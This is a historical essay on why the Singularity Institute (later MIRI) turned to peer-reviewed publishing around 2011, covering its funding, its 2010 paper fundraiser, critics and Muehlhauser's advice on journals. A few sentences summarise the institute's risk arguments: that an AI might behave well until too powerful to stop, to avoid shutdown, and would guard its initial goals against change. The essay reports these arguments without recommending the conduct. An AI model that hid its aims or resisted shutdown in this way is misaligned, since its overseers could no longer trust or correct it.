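# Why the Singularity Institute turned to academic publishing around 2011

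## The institute and its writing before 2010

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small research charity in California that worked on the dangers and benefits of machines smarter than people. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and its archived pages show the new name even on text written years earlier. For its first decade the institute published mostly on its own websites. In 2011 and 2012 its staff began to write for peer-reviewed books, conference proceedings and journals. This took time from a handful of researchers, and staff and supporters argued in public over whether it was worth it.

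Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). It first aimed to speed up the arrival of AI. Yudkowsky then stopped believing that a very intelligent machine would turn out well by default. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he wrote that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity, and that he took six years to notice. By 2011 the institute's stated mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

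### The intelligence explosion and Friendly AI

The central worry goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. If engineers built a machine that was better than they were at designing AI, it could improve its own design. The improved version would be an even better designer, and the process would repeat until the machines were far more intelligent than humans. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

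Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the speed of the self-improvement loop depends on two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones are harder to find. They expected the first pressure to outweigh the second. They thought software was the bottleneck, and that by the time the right software was written, there might be enough cheap hardware to run many copies at high speed. They gave no dates and did not model either pressure, but they listed building such models as work for other researchers.

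The institute's writers thought an AI could endanger people without hating them, because it might pursue some other goal using the energy and materials humans need to survive. Such an AI might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop, since being shut down early would defeat its goal. The writers had equally large hopes for an AI that shared human aims, which they thought could help end diseases and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

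Yudkowsky called the good outcome Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined it by behaviour, as an AI that can make plans in the real world and acts in ways that benefit people and do not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. The 2010 summary emphasized motives, which must be benevolent and stay that way while the AI rewrites itself. An AI might make a million successive changes to its own code, and every one must avoid catastrophic effects. Yudkowsky and his co-authors thought this was possible in principle and used Gandhi to explain why. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he does not want to kill now. An AI that can foresee the results of its own changes should likewise protect whatever goals it starts with, so the choice of those goals is all-important.

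### People and money

Few people worked at the institute. Yudkowsky was its best-known researcher and Michael Vassar its president. Two other researchers, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, were looking by early 2011 for places in academia that would publish the group's ideas, according to interview notes by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell (Karnofsky 2011). Louie Helm, another staff member, later wrote a book chapter on machine ethics with Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser, who had earlier been interested in the philosophy of religion, arrived only in 2011, as an intern who had recently quit an IT job. He became executive director that November.

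The Singularity Institute's ally inside a university was the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy that opened in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its academic staff studied many of the same risks. Bostrom also sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board.

In its early years the institute operated mostly over the internet and was funded by futurists and by transhumanists, who want technology to extend human abilities. According to the April 2011 version of Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* article, a 2004 appeal raised $35,000. In early 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, and donations grew. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched up to $100,000 in donations during a drive that ended in February 2006.

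Large donors provided much of the budget from then on. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, lists $323,000 in gifts from Thiel and two other men in 2007. Its author had expected a broad base of small donors but found that the institute relied heavily on a few large ones and had reserves too small to cover a year's spending. In 2009 the institute took in $631,794 and reported a theft of $118,803. When Karnofsky asked about finances in February 2011, staff estimated spending at about $500,000 a year and the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000 and Salamon $36,000. Because so much of the money came from a few wealthy people, their opinion of the institute's competence mattered a great deal.

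The annual Singularity Summit, a conference on emerging technology, began at Stanford in 2006 with an audience of about 1,300. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute started to charge fees and accept sponsors, and the 2010 event made a profit. LessWrong, the institute's online forum on rationality and AI, opened in 2009 and had more than 100,000 visitors a month by 2011. The institute described the community around LessWrong as a critical source of funding and talent. So the institute could already find donors and recruits without going through universities.

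### Four kinds of academic publication

The later dispute over papers turned on what each kind costs, how long it takes and how much anyone respects it.

A working paper is the easiest kind of academic paper to publish. The authors write it in academic form, with an abstract and references, and post the file themselves. Readers can have it the same day. But no outsider has vetted it, so a professor who has never heard of the authors has little reason to open it.

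An author submits a journal article to one journal at a time. If the editor thinks it worth considering, two or three specialists read it, usually anonymously, and recommend rejection, revision or acceptance. Each round takes months, and a year or two between first submission and print is common. The best philosophy journals reject more than 95% of submissions, and a rejected author has to start again at another journal. Before submitting, the author also has to read the existing literature, cite it and adopt its vocabulary, which can take longer than working out the argument. Muehlhauser's 2011 list *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* includes the time, money and expertise that publishing requires. In most fields, though, journal articles are the kind of publication that universities and grant-makers respect most.

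Conferences have submission deadlines, and authors usually get a decision within a few months, after a single round of review that may cover only an abstract. Authors pay for their own travel. In computer science, a paper in the proceedings of a leading conference can count for as much as a journal article, but a philosophy talk counts for little until it is published as an article.

Editors often invite contributors to write chapters for an edited volume, an academic book with a different author for each chapter. An invited chapter is more likely to be accepted, and reviewers' comments tend to lead to revisions rather than rejection. The chapter also gains some prestige from the publisher and the editors. The drawback is delay, because the book cannot go to press until every contributor has delivered.

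### Web documents and three book chapters

Nearly everything the institute wrote before 2010 was a working paper or something less formal. *Creating Friendly AI* began as a digression from a longer paper on AI design, which Yudkowsky set aside in September 2000 to write what he called a small subpaper. Yudkowsky (2001) told a mailing list, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, that eight months later the subpaper was more than twice as long as the rest of the parent work. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June 2001, with a version number and version history like software. It included a list of frequently asked questions drawn from years of mailing-list arguments. It also had a glossary, which fills more than forty pages in the institute's later typeset edition, because Yudkowsky had invented much of the vocabulary. He invited academics and futurists to send comments by email.

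In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered what goals a Friendly AI should have. His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known more. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should make this kind of correction for humanity as a whole and act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", wherever people's corrected wishes agree. He named three possible problems and treated each as a matter of degree. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's corrected wishes are, "muddle" is how much they contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he is now. If spread and muddle are too large, the AI should leave the matter undecided and call a programmer, or shut down.

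The essay is much less formal than a journal article. Yudkowsky opens by saying that the text will not be badly out of date until late June, when he plans to have an unexpected insight, and then adds that the insight took two days. Muehlhauser later used the essay to explain how the institute's writing would have to change for journals.

Yudkowsky then moved to blogging, first on the group blog Overcoming Bias and later on LessWrong. By 2009 he had finished the Sequences, a large collection of essays on rationality. Blogging brought criticism quickly. In the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, for example, readers argued about whether every mind can be described as maximising a single measure of value, and Yudkowsky joined in. But the critics were whoever followed the blog, and no editor could make him answer them or revise his posts.

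Three texts did go through peer review, all of them book chapters by Yudkowsky. The editors Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin requested the first, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), for a book on general AI. It divided the workings of a mind into five layers, from code up to deliberation. Yudkowsky put the draft on the institute's website in 2002, but the book did not come out until 2007. The 2004 essay already contains the idea that intelligence is a process for steering the future towards a narrow set of outcomes, which he credits with breaking his old view of AI. Readers of the printed chapter were therefore getting opinions at least three years out of date. A reader of the free online draft raised one of the objections that he recalls as telling, that his AI design stayed too close to the human mind.

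The other two chapters, which Yudkowsky had written in 2005, appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press in 2008. One surveyed the mental biases that distort people's judgement of large disasters, and the other presented AI as both a danger and a remedy. The publisher gave them more standing than anything else the institute had produced, but the institute already knew the editors of all three chapters. Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Goertzel had supplied a line of praise for the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, and by 2009 he held the title of director of research at the institute. The chapters are therefore weak evidence that the staff could pass review by referees who had never heard of them.

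The institute did not rank its work by peer review. Its 2011 plan lists six foundational publications, and only one, the *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter on AI, had been peer-reviewed.

### Why the staff wrote this way

Yudkowsky never attended college. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his prose. Salamon and Shulman had no doctorates. People learn the conventions of journal articles mostly in graduate school, from supervisors who correct their drafts, and keep following them because hiring and promotion depend on it. Donors paid the institute's salaries, and nobody there needed a publication list to keep a job.

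Yudkowsky also had an argument against seeking credentials. Some people who rejected his ideas told him to come back with a PhD. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), he replied that they had immediately dismissed the ideas as science fiction or cult talk, and only afterwards cited his lack of a degree. If he earned a PhD, he wrote, they would tell him that plenty of people have one. His example was Eric Drexler, who received the same advice after proposing molecular-scale machines. Drexler spent six years writing up the technical details and earned his doctorate, but as far as Yudkowsky had heard, none of the people who had asked for it changed their minds. This is a single case, known partly by hearsay, and it concerns strangers' first reactions. The essay does not discuss specialists who rely on peer review to decide what to read. Yudkowsky did not rule out a doctorate, and on LessWrong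 he repeated a standing offer to write a thesis on decision theory for any university that would let him skip the years of classes.

Another reason was that the institute kept changing its plans, and a website suits people who expect to revise their views within the year. In July 2001 the institute launched Flare, a programming language designed for building AI, then dropped it when Yudkowsky decided that it solved the wrong problem. Staff told Karnofsky that such changes were one reason they had so little to impress outsiders with.

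In 2009 some of the staff tried a more academic route. The institute started a Visiting Fellows programme, which housed students and other guests while they worked on its projects. One guest, quoted in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, described a five-week summer stay spent partly on papers with Shulman and Nick Tarleton. That year staff and visitors took four papers to two conferences on computing and philosophy, one in Spain in July and one in the Asia-Pacific region in October. Shulman helped write three of them, including one on how rival AI projects might avoid a race won by whoever cuts the most corners on safety. In the fourth, Salamon and her co-authors argued that forecasters should replace stories about the future of AI with probability distributions. The institute later left all four out of its count of peer-reviewed work, and at the end of 2009 it still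 had no article in an established journal.

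## 2010: donors are asked to pay for papers, and critics ask where the papers are

On 23 December 2009, at least a year before Muehlhauser arrived, the Singularity Institute asked its donors to pay for academic papers. Five supporters had put up $100,000 to match donations made by 28 February 2010, the staff wrote in *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009). If the campaign succeeded, the institute would have $200,000 for the coming year's work.

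### The Singularity Research Challenge

Donors could give to the general fund or pick a project from a list of grant proposals, many of them for academic papers. Once donations covered a proposal's cost, the institute publicly committed to the project. The staff expected to pay for some of the others from general funds but warned that many would not go ahead without earmarked money.

The staff announced in *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010) that the campaign had reached its goal on the last day. The campaign's counter then showed $78,455 in the general fund, so donors had assigned only about $21,500 to particular projects, and some of that was for hosting visitors. Shulman later recalled that only two papers received earmarked money and that most donors were not interested in choosing a project.

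Some donors explained their choices on LessWrong. One considered funding a paper on how many lives a dollar could save, but gave $500 to the general fund because the institute seemed a better judge of where the money should go. Another sent 35 euros for a paper on collective action problems, but expected the money to end up in the general fund anyway. A third member joked that the paper had run into a collective action problem itself, since everyone would benefit from it but each donor would rather let the others pay.

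These donors may well have wanted papers. People who trust a charity's staff have little reason to overrule them. But the prospect of a paper evidently persuaded few of them to give. They already believed that AI was dangerous and that the institute was worth supporting. A peer-reviewed article was more likely to matter to people who had not given yet.

In its next appeal, in December 2010, the institute advertised its conference talks, the Singularity Summit and a newly drafted book on rationality, but named no papers for donors to fund. According to MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!*, donors gave the full $125,000 that Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, had offered to match. Publishing was still a goal of the management. In his first message as president, on the same MIRI blog, Vassar had promised "particular attention to the publication of research" and gave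 Yudkowsky's two Oxford chapters as examples.

### What became of the papers

In 2011 a LessWrong reader asked what had happened to the papers from the Challenge. Shulman listed eight in the comments on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, and none had yet appeared in a journal.

Two had become conference papers. The one on the coherence of human goals went to AGI-10, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It opened in Lugano on 5 March 2010, according to AGI-10's *Kurzweil Prizes*. That was five days after the fundraiser ended, so the authors must have done most of the work before the donations were in. A project called "Software Minds and Endogenous Growth", which had received no earmarked money, led to a paper for the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP) that October. The *Timeline of Carl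 Shulman publications* lists it as "Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity", by Shulman and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute.

Three papers lost their venues. Two of them, already funded before the Challenge began, had been submitted to a special issue of *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal about AI, but the issue fell through. A conference accepted the third, on how to contain a superintelligence, but then fell through too. This was bad luck, but the group had so few papers in progress that it had little else to publish.

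An outside author agreed to write a paper about philanthropy and AI risk but never delivered it, and the person who took it over had not finished. A paper comparing AGI with whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software, was running late, but Shulman and Sandberg had submitted it to a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The collective action paper became a submission to a book from the academic publisher Springer.

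Shulman blamed the delays on the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. The staff had expected it to be easier to get skilled people to make progress on the papers, through the Visiting Fellows programme and other means. In March 2010 they had added a link to the Challenge proposals, as a list of current projects, to their *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. They offered fellows room, board and airfare but no stipend. Most stays lasted two or three months, so a fellow who drafted a journal article would probably have left before the referees replied.

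Shulman also admitted that the institute had badly failed to deliver the reporting it had planned. One critic in the thread complained that the promised papers did not exist. He offered the institute at least $10 for each peer-reviewed paper on AI safety and doubted that he would have to pay even once in the next 50 years. Another reader took this as evidence that the institute should put more effort into publishing in journals. Someone else objected that people who do not care about journals rarely comment to say so.

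The institute also had papers from outside the Challenge. Shulman mentioned one by Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI, and one he had written with Bostrom on what human evolution implies about the difficulty of building AI. Both had a co-author at Oxford, as did the two papers with Sandberg. The institute's staff were making the most progress when they worked with professional academics.

### A book on the institute's own subject

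Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, organised a track at the 2010 ECAP conference on the "singularity", a loose name for the upheaval that an intelligence explosion or similar technology might bring. In *Singularity Call For Papers*, Shulman shared the invitation to submit papers with LessWrong, offered to discuss drafts, and said the institute might pay for travel. He wrote that good papers could "legitimate and cultivate the field" and so reduce the danger to humanity, but that poor ones could do the reverse.

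By November Eden was also working on a book. In *The Singularity Hypothesis*, Eden, Søraker, Moor and the philosopher Eric Steinhart invited essays for a peer-reviewed volume in a Springer series. They wanted abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words by 15 January 2011 and essays of about 7,000 words by 30 September. They gave 30 February 2012 as a tentative date for announcing their decisions and hoped to publish by the end of that year.

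Anyone who sent a paper on the intelligence explosion to an ordinary journal first had to convince the editor that the topic was respectable, but Eden and his co-editors already thought it was. In Singularity Hypotheses' *Motivation (David Chalmers)* (2010), they quoted Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind, who thought people should take the argument for a singularity seriously. He had observed that academics mostly ignored the subject and left it to internet forums and popular books, and the editors hoped to change that. They also knew the institute's work. Their reading list, Singularity Hypotheses' *References*, included an essay by Yudkowsky and, for beginners, a talk Salamon had given at the 2009 Singularity Summit.

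The format suited the institute too. Authors could start with a short abstract before spending months on an essay. The editors wanted the essays to be readable by scientifically literate non-specialists, much the same audience the institute had been addressing on its blogs. But they insisted on language free of speculation and might print critical commentaries beside the essays, so the institute would have to defend its ideas to people who did not share them.

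LessWrong readers discussed the call in *Singularity nonfiction compilation to be written*. One considered submitting a general introduction to the institute's views, but doubted it would fit into 15 pages and expected to cite mostly Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Another predicted that well-known people, mostly academics, would take the places. The book eventually included two chapters by institute staff.

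The collective action project shows how the staff adapted. In their abstract, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) compared a race to build advanced AI with the race for nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs between 1945 and 1964, at intervals of three to eight years. If an intelligence explosion made research fast enough, a lead of a few months could put one country many technological generations ahead of its rivals. The leader would get most of the benefit, while an accident could kill everyone, so each country would be tempted to take more risk than was good for them collectively. A treaty would also be hard to police, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, while nuclear weapons need rare materials and large equipment.

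Shulman and Armstrong promised a game-theoretic model for the full paper. In it, the risk of disaster would depend on the number of competitors, luck in how long development takes, how much speed a competitor gains by taking risks, and how much competitors care about building safe AI first.

Only two of the abstract's 26 references are to Yudkowsky. Another is to a 1946 study, later declassified, of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Shulman and Armstrong took their account of the intelligence explosion from Chalmers and much of their evidence from the history of nuclear weapons, rather than coining terms as Yudkowsky had in 2001.

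### Critics on LessWrong

Some complaints about the institute (SIAI) came from its own forum. In August 2010 one member posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*. That month another critic posted *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. He agreed that governments and universities neglected threats to human survival, but thought the institute had a public relations problem. In 2014 he added a note saying that his picture of the institute had been somewhat unrepresentative and that his concerns, though legitimate, had mattered less than he had thought.

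In 2010, a LessWrong member complained that the institute had no public ties to mainstream institutions with relevant expertise. A defender replied that the institute ran LessWrong jointly with the Future of Humanity Institute, that Google and *Scientific American* were partners of the Singularity Summit, and that its researchers had published academic papers, which he linked. He wrote that the staff might not have done the best possible job of engaging with academics, but that it was false to say they were not trying.

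A third member looked at the papers and said that academics would call most of them technical reports. He argued that an academic publication needs a journal that arranges at least some unbiased review, gives critics a place to respond, keeps the article permanently available and gets it into citation indexes. He suggested that the Future of Humanity Institute might sponsor such a journal. Someone answered that suitable journals already existed, including *Minds and Machines*, and that the institute's staff were preparing to submit their current papers.

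The original critic withdrew the claim about affiliations but kept asking about the papers. He recalled Yudkowsky once saying that academia had not rejected his ideas, because he had never done the work of getting its attention. The critic asked why Yudkowsky didn't do that work. Another member guessed that the institute had little time and more important goals. This member also argued that most academic work relies on volume, which is a drawback in Friendly AI research, where a small error could do enormous harm. This is a poor argument against peer review, because if errors are that dangerous, the institute had more reason than most to let outside specialists look for them.

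### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the institute had helped fund OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, which was the only work he directed as the institute's director of research. He had given up that title but was still an adviser when he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* on his blog on 29 October 2010. People influenced by the institute had been commenting on the blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everybody.

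The "Scary Idea" is the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for it, and he asked readers to send him a link if he had missed one. Meanwhile, he assembled a version of the argument himself from four claims he had often heard.

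One claim was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible. Supporters of the institute also thought human values so fragile that an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. Goertzel replied that human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, so they are probably robust.

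The argument also depends on a "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion too fast for people to have much hope of stopping it. Goertzel considered this possible, but very unlikely until an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. Supporters of the institute believed a hard takeoff would almost certainly go badly unless the AI was provably Friendly from the start. Goertzel thought nobody could estimate those odds without experimenting on early AGI systems.

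He accepted that the conclusion makes sense if all four claims are true. But he had seen no careful argument for most of them, and showing that a disaster is possible does not show that it is likely. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. The IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, republished the full text, in which he pointed out that such a proof would depend on current physics and on a precise definition of safety that nobody had. He preferred to build simple AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers or robot butlers, and study how they behaved.

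The institute did have replies to some of this. The 2010 summary by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues addresses many of the same points, but it does not model the speed of self-improvement, which was one of the points Goertzel disputed. Muehlhauser later recalled in *Is community-collaborative article production possible?* that when he arrived at the institute, he was surprised to find enough material for 30 to 60 unwritten papers in blog posts, mailing lists and people's heads.

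A well-organised web page would have met Goertzel's request and cost much less than a journal article, which he had not asked for. Peer review mattered to people who could not judge the argument for themselves or did not have time to try.

### GiveWell waits for results

Karnofsky was one of those people. In mid-2010, he wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He said in the comments that he distrusted arguments that would sound equally good whatever the facts and whoever was doing the work. He preferred projects with some tangible result expected in the short or medium term, because they could then be proved wrong.

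When Karnofsky interviewed the staff in February 2011, he argued that if they had rare insight, they should be able to turn it into something that many people attempt and few achieve, such as patents, publications or commercial products. He gave little weight to their existing publications, which were in philosophy.

The staff answered that they were already challenging themselves with a "push to get published in traditional academic journals". Peter de Blanc, a research fellow, had submitted a paper to the next AGI conference. The staff were less sure about patents and products, since knowledge about building AGI could help someone else build a dangerous one. Karnofsky suggested speech recognition or translation software as harmless alternatives, but the staff disagreed. That left papers as one of the few ways to prove their ability without revealing how to build an AGI. Karnofsky said he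 would hold back until he saw the achievements.

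## March 2011: the case for writing for journals

In March 2011, a month after Karnofsky's interview with the staff, Luke Muehlhauser posted *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* on LessWrong. He did not yet work for the institute. He had quit his IT job after the Visiting Fellows programme accepted him, and was spending eight hours a day on a paper and a book about Friendly AI. Some readers took the post for an ultimatum, so he added a note at the top saying he was making recommendations and wanted to help carry them out.

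His interest in the subject was fairly new. When he had read only a little of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularized the word "singularity", he thought such talk rather silly. Then he came across the arguments of Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers, and by March it seemed pointless to him to work on anything but Friendly AI.

The post originally gave advice about philosophy journals. Muehlhauser soon changed this to cognitive science journals because the papers he read mixed philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and AI research, the fields that cognitive science combines to study the mind. He thought much of the institute's work belonged in mathematics and computer science journals, but he did not know how to get published in them.

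### A field that had not caught up

Muehlhauser estimated that he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically. He concluded that on the most important issues the field was still behind where Yudkowsky had been in about 2001. He suggested that one cause was the institute's failure to publish a paper in an established peer-reviewed journal in its ten years of existence. Almost every other research institute of that age had done so.

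He granted that the staff could work faster by staying out of journals, since they did not have to read hundreds of papers, most of them useless, and then write their own in the approved style. But academics had not learned what the staff had worked out, because nobody had told them in their own language and journals.

He was right about the journals, although the institute did have Yudkowsky's three book chapters and a handful of conference papers. His verdict on machine ethics is harder to accept. He did not say which issues the field was behind on, and he was comparing it with a writer who had recently changed his mind about what to do with his life. He also complained in the comments that about 30% of the papers came from people who expected deontological ethics, which judges acts by rules rather than by their results, to solve the problem. Those people may have disagreed with Yudkowsky's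 approach rather than lagged behind it.

A reader doubted that journals were the obstacle. *Time* magazine had mentioned the institute's plan to build Friendly AI, and the reader thought a specialist who saw the article would surely be curious enough to look up the phrase. Muehlhauser replied that academics always have more to read than they have time for, and that many save time by reading only what has passed peer review. He imagined an academic opening *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* anyway and recognising an "idealized preference" theory, which says that what is good for people is what they would want under ideal conditions, such as having all the facts. Philosophers had published many objections to such theories, and the academic would probably stop reading on finding that Yudkowsky answered none of them.

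This is a plausible account of how a busy specialist behaves, but neither man had asked one.

### Donors and reputation

Muehlhauser gave five reasons for the institute to publish in journals, a list he replaced in 2012. The first concerned money. He wrote that many donors know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would think more highly of an institute that produced journal articles.

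He named no such donors, and what the institute knew about its existing donors suggested the opposite. Most donors to the 2010 Research Challenge had been able to fund a specific paper but chose not to. Jaan Tallinn had used another method to decide whether to give. The staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and that he became a donor after finding nobody.

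Karnofsky is better evidence for Muehlhauser's view, since he was waiting for achievements before recommending the institute. But he also said that a conversation with Tallinn was probably his best next step in the short term, so one respected supporter might have influenced him as much as an article. And he gave little weight to papers in philosophy, the field Muehlhauser knew best.

Papers might still have influenced Karnofsky indirectly. He told the staff that he knew too little about AI to trust his own intuitions, so he looked to people who should know more. The famous ones mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments, and those he knew personally disagreed with them. If journal articles had drawn such people into a serious discussion, he could have used it to judge the arguments.

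Muehlhauser's next reason was reputation. He thought the institute's views would look less like a cult's if they appeared in mainstream journals. Commenters mostly agreed. One said that if philosophers took the institute seriously, people who respect philosophers would too. Another thought papers would be worth writing for the sake of reputation alone, even if they explained nothing.

Yudkowsky had predicted in a 2008 essay on credentials that writing for journals would not work on people who had already dismissed his ideas. Muehlhauser was more concerned with academics who had not looked at them. For those academics, a journal's acceptance is a quick sign that at least two specialists found the paper worth printing, and the institute had no other easy way to give strangers that evidence.

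### Questions, allies and critics

The institute's staff and LessWrong's members kept having to answer beginners' questions. Muehlhauser's example was "Why not just program the AI to maximize human happiness?" The existing answer was spread over dozens of blog posts and articles that depended on each other and used unfamiliar vocabulary. He wanted short papers that each answered one such question, with references, in terms any academic would understand.

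The time saved would depend on whether the people asking could get the papers. One commenter found that nearly all the journals Muehlhauser had recommended charged readers. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* was free to read and apparently free to publish in, and *Utilitas*, an ethics journal, also seemed to be open. Muehlhauser answered that the institute could post copies on its website where the journal gave permission, as it already did with Yudkowsky's book chapters. That would work, but most beginners would then be reading a clear, short text on a website, which would save the staff just as much time without being published in a journal.

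Journals were more useful for the fourth reason, which was to bring in able people who might make progress on Friendly AI themselves. Muehlhauser mentioned Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a philosopher interested in machine ethics, who might never have heard of Yudkowsky, or might have heard of him and decided not to spend time on work that wasn't peer reviewed. A commenter who favoured publishing added that the institute could recruit academics by writing papers with them. The institute would get their skills, they would get a publication, and the field would gain a researcher. The staff already worked this way with Bostrom and Sandberg, though both men had been interested in the subject beforehand.

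Muehlhauser's original reasons for publishing were the money, standing and help the institute could gain, and what academics could learn from it. A commenter told him that getting criticism ought to be the main purpose of any publication, because specialists might raise problems serious enough to change the institute's direction. Muehlhauser then added criticism as his fifth reason.

The best evidence for the addition soon appeared in the same thread. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and a LessWrong regular, saw Muehlhauser's remark about idealized preference theories and searched for the term. He reported that some of his objections to Yudkowsky's proposal were already standard in the philosophical literature. He then asked what Yudkowsky had added to the existing theories, since Muehlhauser had said that academics who stopped reading Yudkowsky were wrong to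 do so.

Muehlhauser backed down considerably, saying he had meant only that the work on CEV was valuable in general. He called CEV the most ambitious theory of its kind he had seen and said this probably made it more problematic. He did not know whether it overcame the usual objections. He had tried several times to read the paper but got too confused to finish, though he understood the basic plan.

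The question of what an AI should want was central to Friendly AI, and LessWrong's members were rediscovering difficulties with it that philosophers had already found. A referee would probably have pointed this out in 2004. This also weakens Muehlhauser's claim that academics were the ones who needed to catch up.

### How to get a paper accepted

Muehlhauser had never published in a philosophy journal, and said he had not tried. His advice came from people who had. The easiest way in, he wrote, is to be a respected academic at a major university with a long list of publications, or to find a co-author who is. For everyone else he described six steps:

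1. Learn the style. English-speaking philosophers write in a particular way, which values clarity, and guides for undergraduates teach only part of it. The rest comes from reading hundreds of articles until the wrong phrase sounds wrong. He thought Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, an account of how a rational agent should choose, was much closer to this style than the CEV paper, but still not quite there.
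2. Use the field's vocabulary and categories. Authors may propose a new term, but they have to explain the existing ones first and argue that the new one is better.
3. Put the paper in context. It should open with a short overview of the field, separate the question it will answer from those it won't, explain how others have answered it, and then argue that its own answer is an improvement, citing the literature throughout.
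4. Ask for comments. Once there is a good third draft, the author should send it to the philosophers whose work it discusses most. He expected them to read it, because philosophers get little attention, and to reply within a month or two.
5. Pick a realistic journal. Beginners should start with established but less prestigious ones. For the CEV paper he would eventually have aimed at *Minds and Machines*, *IEEE Intelligent Systems* or the *International Journal of Applied Philosophy*. After a few successes an author might try *Nous* or the *Journal of Philosophy*, without much hope.
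6. Know your strengths. Searching the literature is a slog, and someone who has brilliant ideas but hates research should find a partner who enjoys it.

He collected smaller tips in the comments. Someone with no publications could begin with a book review, after asking the journal's editor whether they wanted one. Some journals print discussion pieces of under 3,000 words that respond to an article they have published. He advised authors to check how long each journal takes to reply, since most will not consider a paper already under review at another journal.

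An academic from a field with a similar professional structure said the advice looked great. Another commenter, more optimistic than Muehlhauser, thought getting published was not that hard. He wrote that most journals hide the author's name from the referees, so the institute's lack of a university connection would not count against it. Neither estimated how long the process would take. Reading hundreds of articles, writing three drafts and waiting two months for comments would take a beginner most of a year, and a journal might then need another year or two. An outsider who started in March 2011 could hardly expect to see an article in print before the end of 2012.

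Muehlhauser suggested that volunteers with university library access could help by downloading every paper that matched certain keywords and emailing them to whoever was writing the article. For his own research on Friendly AI, he had downloaded every paper he could find on about ten keywords, skimmed them, listed the ones that mattered and read those closely. But he was sceptical when a reader proposed that people could each write up a different concept, saying that hardly anyone has the training to think and write like a mainstream philosopher.

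### Rewriting the CEV paper

To show what the second step involves, Muehlhauser imagined that it was 2004 and he and Yudkowsky were writing *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* together for a journal. He stressed that he was not criticising the original, which Yudkowsky had not written for a journal.

They would first have to explain that the paper was about how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically. In 2004 there were only about two dozen works on this subject, and it had no agreed name. Peter Danielson had called it "artificial morality" in 1992, Colin Allen and his co-authors had called it "computational ethics" in 2000, and Yudkowsky called it "Friendly AI". The two writers would cite this literature, choose a name and define it.

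They would then do the same for each of Yudkowsky's own terms. The first was "volition", the sense in which Fred, in the essay's diamond example, wants box B even though he asks for box A. Muehlhauser thought no new word was necessary, because philosophers already had a large and precise literature on "informed desires" and what someone "would want if fully informed". A journal would expect the authors to pick one version of this vocabulary and cite the people who used it.

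| Yudkowsky's term | What it covers | Muehlhauser's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Volition | What a person wants once mistakes about the facts are set aside | Informed desire, or what an agent would want if fully informed |
| Extrapolation, in the box example | Correcting the choice of box while the wish for the diamond stays the same | The distinction between means and ends |
| Extrapolation, in the full proposal | Working out what people would want if they had grown and changed | A change in a person's ends |
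| Spread | How unpredictable the corrected wishes are | Uncertainty |
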